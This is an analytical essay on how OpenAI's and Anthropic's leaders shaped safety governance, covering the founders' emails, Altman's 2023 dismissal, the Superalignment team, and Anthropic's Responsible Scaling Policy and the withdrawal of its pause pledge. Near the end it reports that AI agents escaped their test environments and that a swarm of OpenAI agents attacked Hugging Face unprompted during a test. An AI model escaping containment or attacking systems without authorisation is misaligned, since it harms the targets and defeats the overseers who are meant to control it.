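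The founders' first remedy was to publish their research so that everyone would have it, but within a month of the launch they privately regarded this openness as temporary. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the emails wrote to Musk that openness might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever answered that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

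These documents show that the founders feared concentrated power before OpenAI had any real priorities, but fear may not have been their only motive. A new lab trying to hire researchers away from Google needed something Google couldn't offer, and Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. As the launch approached, Altman reported with satisfaction that the new recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

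### The quarrel over Musk's control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published his email and others in answer to Musk's lawsuit, and chose ones that helped its case. But the emails leave little doubt that all sides were then willing to turn the lab into a business, though they disagreed about who would run it.

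Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. In September he also described a board with four directors appointed by the first investors, meaning mostly Musk, and three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

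Another clause in the same email undermines that assurance, because it let new directors join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four appointees on a board of seven, Musk could have blocked every newcomer and kept his majority for as long as he liked. He said he didn't expect to fill his four seats at once, and he may have sincerely intended to give up control, but these rules would have left that decision to him.

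Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. But on 20 September 2017, they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear of Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had insisted on the title of chief executive although he said he hated the job, and they took this as a sign that absolute control mattered a great deal to him.

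They also admitted that they had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing him, and that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had made them careless about control. They said Altman had stood his ground when they had not. But they had doubts about him too, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, summarized Altman's private comments for Musk. By her account, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages childish at times, and disliked how much they had told the rest of the staff.

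Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk promised to hold control only at first but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk supposedly said that perhaps control should pass to his children. Altman told the jury that they had started OpenAI partly because AGI should not be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). He added that in his experience the leaders of successful startups rarely give up power.

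It is hard to say how much of the founders' resistance to Musk was principle, because refusing him served both their principles and their interests. Altman also testified that he was frustrated because Musk's proposed division of shares did not reflect the other founders' work. Musk's court filings quoted Brockman's private journal to support a less flattering story, and OpenAI answered in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had picked the quotations to mislead.

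Musk then proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb the lab. The others declined, and he left the board in February 2018. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) recounts testimony about the farewell meeting from Joshua Achiam, then a new researcher and now OpenAI's "chief futurist". Musk said he wanted to move faster on AGI elsewhere, and several safety staff asked whether he was about to start a race. Achiam called a race unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The story is limited as an example of dissent, because Musk was leaving and could do nothing to Achiam's career. Achiam was also testifying for OpenAI, in which he has held more than $10 million of shares.

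### What the Charter took from the founders

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles meant to guide the organization until AGI arrived. Altman had sent Musk a draft the week before, and Musk replied within the hour that it sounded fine. Most of the Charter's main ideas appear in the founders' earlier letters, sometimes in nearly the same words.

| Idea | In the founders' letters | In the Charter |
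|---|---|---|
| Spread power | Altman, June 2015: AI for "individual empowerment" | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" |
| Whom OpenAI serves | Brockman, January 2018: "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" |
| Refuse to race | Brockman, January 2018: no "down-to-the-wire race" | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it |
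| Stay in front | Sutskever, July 2017: "Have the best AI results each year" | OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" |
| Publish less over time | Sutskever, January 2016: be less open as AI gets closer | Expect safety concerns to reduce publishing |

Textual evidence of a founder's influence is rarely stronger than this, because the letters are dated and came first. But OpenAI credited feedback from many people inside and outside the organization, and some of them may have given the founders these ideas. The founders certainly listened to safety staff at the time. In January 2018, when Altman was considering raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency, he told Musk that the safety team had a lot of concerns about it. Musk also opposed the sale, arguing that OpenAI would lose its credibility, and they dropped the idea.

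The Charter's most unusual clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's leaders would have had to decide whether the rival shared their values, whether it was careful enough, and how close it was. Those who thought Hassabis might become a dictator would presumably have decided that DeepMind did not qualify. The promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when OpenAI had no product to give up, and the Charter also committed OpenAI to leading the field.

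The founders were also optimistic about solving the technical problem of safety. In the email that supplied the Charter's language about humanity, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve it, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He still put safety ahead of winning, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

### The power to dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. Only a minority of directors could hold shares, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman took no direct stake, and he later told Musk that the board could cancel all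 the equity if safety required it.

The structure was a thorough defence against greedy owners. The founders designed its rules about votes and shares just after spending a year arguing with a man who wanted both. But nothing in the structure dealt with the danger of a chief executive whom the staff and investors would follow if they left the company. The board also depended on that chief executive for information. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined it in November 2018, testified that the structure could work only if the leadership kept the directors informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

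By late 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. By then Sutskever had considered acting against Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to his testimony covered in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the request of directors, he put together a 52-page document in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

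Some of this material became public in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation in the New Yorker. According to Tech Brew, they used Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had left with others to start Anthropic, to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments as it grew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes a description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, although they wrote the memos and notes while they worked there.

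Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also alleged that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the directors voiced "extreme concern" that nobody had consulted them. During the trial, one of Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one.

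Altman denies the general charge of dishonesty. He told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, that there had been misunderstandings, and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". His only comment on the people who had called him a liar was that he had heard them say it.

On 17 November 2023 four directors removed Altman, and the board announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She has rejected the guess, made by many people, that the directors had seen some frightening new result. Safety was involved indirectly, because directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release. McCauley said the stakes were about to get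 a lot higher. Sutskever testified that the way Altman behaved was no help in reaching "any grand goal", such as building AGI safely.

### Five days in November

Nobody had prepared the staff, the investors or Microsoft. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and learned of the decision moments before the public did. The investment firm Thrive was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares. It paused the deal and indicated it would proceed only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return and said he had wanted to stabilize OpenAI.

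Nearly all the employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, but for very different reasons. Murati had complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and accused him of undermining her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her complaint was mainly about management, not safety, and she still wanted him to stay as chief executive because she thought the company might collapse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she feared the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have any say. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he had backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

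People may therefore have signed the letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Some surely admired him, and many stood to lose a great deal of money. Whatever their motives, the threat worked, and Altman returned in less than five days. The directors had explored one alternative, a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he was not excited about it.

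Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Altman had proposed this board in a text message to Nadella during the negotiations, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of an investigation into what had happened. Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

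The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not a full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, that it had fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Toner and Murati later gave fairly similar accounts of the cause under oath. The findings don't settle whether Altman lied, and conduct that doesn't require a chief executive's dismissal can still justify it.

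In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had expected threats to leave to lose their force as the company succeeded. They were right that one person's resignation would matter less. But six years later, when OpenAI was far bigger, several hundred people threatened to follow Altman out, and their threat overturned the board's lawful decision to dismiss him. Altman had little voting power and no direct shares, but he had enough informal authority that the directors could not make the dismissal last, despite their formal control.

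Most of the sworn evidence about these events comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity. The witnesses had competing interests. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, Murati has her own AI company, and Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever's testimony is perhaps the most credible of the three, because he criticized Altman even though much of his own fortune depends on Altman's success.

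On 18 May 2026, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI after a three-year limit had run out (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

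### The safety teams and their computing power

Four months before the firing, OpenAI had announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control machines much more intelligent than themselves. Shapira reports in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that one member called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Sutskever would make the work his main focus and lead it with another researcher, Jan Leike.

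That promise covered only a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the total later quadrupled, the promised amount would be just 5% of it. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) said OpenAI did not deliver even that amount. Teams could ask for extra capacity between quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned Superalignment down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati, among others, took part in the decisions.

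In May 2024 both leaders left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the wider research division. Holmes made a respectable case for this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work next to the people building the models may have more effect than a separate group, but they are also easier to reassign.

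Sutskever's conviction is probably the best explanation for why the team existed. OpenAI made it a priority when he chose to lead it, and closed it within weeks of his departure, six months after he had lost his seat on the board. But the refusals seem to have resulted more from competition for chips. Sutskever had written in 2017 that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A company that believed this would be reluctant to give safety experiments processors it could use for its next model. No source shows that Altman personally ordered the refusals, but he could have reversed them, and OpenAI's public promise of 20% gave him a good reason to.

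Employees who left OpenAI at that time also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, was prepared to give up his shares so that he could speak. After journalists revealed the clause in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Even if OpenAI never enforced it, the threat may help explain why so few former employees gave their reasons for leaving.

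Campbell belonged to another group, AGI Readiness, which studied what would happen if a small number of companies controlled most of the world's AI. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to prevent that kind of control. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving the group. She saw no other post there that would let her continue the work, so she left. OpenAI later also closed a small team called Mission Alignment, which Achiam had led.

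Altman went on saying that concentrated power was a great danger, so a change in the leaders' opinions doesn't explain the end of AGI Readiness very well. Campbell said the company had become less interested in research and more interested in products, which suggests a financial motive. The team's subject may also have counted against it, because a team at a leading lab that studies the concentration of power will sooner or later have to study its own employer, and few executives would fight to keep such a team when budgets are tight.

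### The restructuring, and a new set of principles

In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company. Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company and owns shares worth around $200 billion, according to an estimate OpenAI's lawyer cited in court. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal.

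The need for money best explains the restructuring. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to build safe and powerful AI, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman had an interest in saying so, but Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had all reached much the same conclusion in 2017, and Musk had even registered a company for the purpose. Given how much they distrust each other, circumstances probably forced that conclusion on them. Investors in the October 2024 funding round had also made their money conditional on a new structure.

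The experts at the trial disagreed about a separate choice, how much power the nonprofit should keep. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly valuing what it got in return. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer testifying for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, most of them under looser control than OpenAI's.

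Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This is compatible with their complaint about Altman, although a problem with incentives would outlast any chief executive. The directors acted because of his alleged conduct, and they lost partly because so many people had a financial stake in his return.

Some of the founders' thinking survived all this. In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a successor of sorts to the Charter, under his own name. Its first principle is to resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and its second is empowerment, the word he had used to Musk eleven years before. He wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions on their own. The new principles contain no equivalent of the Charter's promise to stop competing with a more careful rival. The closest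 statement is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Altman also described OpenAI's early worry about releasing the language model GPT-2 as misplaced, and said the company had learned from it to release models step by step and let society adapt. Euronews (2026) also noted the new emphasis on society facing each level of AI as it comes. Altman's belief in spreading AI widely has been very stable, which makes it a good candidate for a priority that comes from the leader. But it also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells AI worldwide. He held the belief several years before OpenAI began selling AI, but nobody can tell how long it would have lasted if it had been bad for business.

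### A proposal to limit AI itself

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

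As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had put forward the week before. It is a score of how well a model predicts text. One takes the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages these by multiplication, and inverts the result:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. Altman and Brockman also wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so a lab would need another test to find out where on the scale the threshold belongs.

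They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing unilaterally if a rival met certain conditions. The new limits would depend on agreement among the labs, because otherwise, the argument goes, the careful ones would fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost".

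The founders' letters already expressed the wish to keep people in control, which explains the proposal's theme but not its timing. By November 2026 AI agents had escaped their test environments, staff at several labs had campaigned for a slower pace, and leaders of rival companies were making their own proposals. People with quite different histories were saying similar things within a few months of each other, which suggests that they were responding to events. Competition best explains the proposal's form, since a company that fears its rivals will prefer a limit that binds them too.

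Altman and his co-author don't entirely agree either. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had said in an interview that both of them thought handing control to AI was a "terrible idea" but that they differed on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). If OpenAI's two most powerful founders disagree about which safeguards are enough, "adequate" will mean whatever they can agree on, at least until somebody outside the company has the right to check.

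## Anthropic: a pledge to pause, and the leaders who withdrew it

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would bind a lab only if its rivals accepted them too. Anthropic had gone further in September 2023, when it promised on its own to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, with a narrow exception in case other developers acted recklessly. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Less than seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

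### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research. His concern about AI safety predates Anthropic by more than four years. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical paper on how AI systems could cause harm by accident.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) retraces the reasoning that led to founding Anthropic. Several organizations could build powerful AI, and the danger would depend on how carefully they trained, tested and restrained their models. A careful company could therefore lower the risk for everyone through its own models and by giving the others something to copy. Staying out would not help, because it would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, as Amodei (2026) put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had also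 argued, in a March 2023 statement of its views, that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models because some problems appear only in those.

Amodei calls the copying a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account. Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

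The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the policy institute GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish one and that 11 others followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on the idea. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, because governments also asked for such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, after Anthropic had published its own.

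Mowshowitz's main objection is that rivals copy a leading company's speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. If even the best current practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then the improvement in safety doesn't justify the added speed.

Before Anthropic adopted the premise that others will build AI anyway, Altman had used it to win Musk's backing for OpenAI, where Amodei then spent years. Each lab founded on this premise adds to the competition that the next founder can cite to justify starting another.

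### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The trust provided for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and under the original plan the number of seats they fill would grow in stages to a majority of the board.

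The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This protects investors from trustees who might ruin the company, but it leaves the Trust weakest when investors unite against it.

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but they lost because staff and investors were ready to follow him. A board elected by the Trust could face the same threat if it dismissed Amodei. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for safety, and they might side with the Trust if they thought he had abandoned safety.

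The Trust had no veto over the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the older versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. From October 2024 that officer was Jared Kaplan, who, like the chief executive, was a founder. Two founders could therefore propose withdrawing the company's best-known safety promise, but the board had to agree.

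### The promise and its exception

The original RSP defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a dangerous capability with the protections Anthropic needed to have ready before a model reached it. For example, Anthropic needed its level 3 protections once a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. These included filters that block dangerous requests and security measures against theft of the model. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

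The pledge had an exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how its wording changed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its protections if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

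The promise had some effect while it lasted. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped devise such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. He credits the RSP with making Claude much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help) on chemical and biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from departments with different bosses and other priorities, and a public deadline helped to get it. But he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

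The policy became more difficult for Anthropic as its models approached the thresholds. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision in its public log of changes. Later that month it switched on its level 3 protections. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. It added that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new policy without that threshold.

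The timing is what one would expect if the company's leaders were willing to keep the pledge only while it required little sacrifice. It doesn't prove bad faith, because a rule's faults also become visible when it starts to restrict what people do.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is based on the argument that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

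This repeats the founding argument that if others will build the technology anyway, a careful company ought to be at the frontier. A company that keeps a promise to stop may not stay there. The promise had been in tension with that argument since 2023, and when Anthropic's leaders had to choose, they withdrew the promise. Whether they chose well depends on how much danger a lab removes by stopping and how much it allows by falling behind. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate of either, and the people who make that estimate own shares whose value depends on the company continuing to build AI.

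The main differences between the old and new policies, drawn largely from Williams and Freund, are these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If protections fall short | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic reports the risk and makes no promise to pause |
| What rivals do | Anthropic starts from strong future protections and may lower them if a rival lacks equivalents | Anthropic starts from its current protections and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
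| AI that does AI research | New duties begin when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | New duties begin when a model can compress two years of progress into one |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |

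A Risk Report explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why the company has decided to continue. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic does not treat them as binding, but it publicly grades itself on whether it meets them.

In the policy, Anthropic also recommends that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, labs restrict what any employee, including the chief executive, can do with a model. But it lists this measure among its recommendations for the industry. Its own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and machines.

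### The reasons, and the objection that leaders can always rewrite a promise

Karnofsky explained the change at length under his own name. He thought the next levels would require security against the best-funded governments, which Anthropic could achieve only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down so much that the effect would be the same. He did not think it would be good for the world if Anthropic did this alone. He argued that a lone pause would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

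He also thought the promise distorted the company's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold could force an enormously expensive response, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. And he had stopped believing there would be one clear moment when a model became dangerous. Nine months after switching on its level 3 protections, and despite a large controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked convincing evidence that the risk those protections addressed was either high or low.

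When the policy came out, Kaplan told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that one company's promises made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

Critics replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if its leaders can change the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. On this view, Anthropic was only ever going to pause if its leaders thought it wise, regardless of the policy's wording. Some critics recalled employees telling them that the RSP bound the company, and some people had apparently chosen jobs partly because of it. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

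The escape clause had always made the promise conditional, but this is only a partial defence of the withdrawal, because Anthropic removed the promise without having to show that the exception applied. To use the clause, Anthropic would have needed a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and it would have had to try to get the government involved. By its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen in February 2026.

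The other defence is that honesty is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. But this defence concedes most of what the critics say. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, its leaders' judgment had been the real safeguard since 2023.

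Williams and Freund have mixed views of the change. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a dramatic signal, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies continuing will attract less attention. They became more positive as they studied the reports and the roadmap, and they note that Anthropic weakened none of its existing protections. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and they observe that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. They think it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

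In a less noticed change, the small group that rewrote Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks in February dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the policy's references to cyber operations. The new policy did not explain why. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category, only something Anthropic was assessing, and the company had other rules against them. But by June its chief executive, Amodei, was citing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the clearest proof that the dangers had arrived.

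### What the later versions changed

None of the changes Anthropic has logged since then restores the promise. In version 3.1 (April 2026), the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a permission it noted it already had.

Version 3.2, later the same month, did more to change who holds power. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it requires the company to brief the trustees regularly. Version 3.0 already required the Trust and the board to approve a report if Anthropic justified going ahead partly by arguing that it would add little to the risk from rivals. The regular briefings address a known weakness of OpenAI's old board, which lacked information, but the trustees still depend on the company for what the briefings contain.

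Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the division between recommendations to the industry, a roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the threshold for automated AI research, to redactions and to how people review the reports. Anthropic has now rewritten or amended its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology moves this fast, but it means outsiders can't rely on any particular sentence for long.

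In February Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would work at least as well as all the outsiders who look for them for rewards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get work done, but it doesn't show that they can replace the old promise, which would have mattered most when Anthropic missed a target.

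### Amodei's change of position in 2026

On 26 January, Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage reproduced in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he urged readers to avoid "doomerism" and complained that some people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

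By June Amodei wanted binding law. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency because rules written before anyone knew what form the risks would take might have missed the important ones. Now that the risks were "clearly here", he proposed regulating the most capable models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of research, and the government could block its release.

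That month Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or to pause it for a time. A blogger who quoted the statement in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) found it convenient for the company, since revenue from existing models would continue during a pause.

Amodei's September essay went beyond testing to address the speed of AI progress, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees,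 that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such evaluators.

On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation, summarized in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace across the industry. For the speed limit, he suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

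He still rejected a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic, on its own, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed the training of its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

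How much time would these measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
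| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By the same model, the six-week delay in training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland suspects the last one is somewhat too low. He welcomes the steps but would rather pause research and negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

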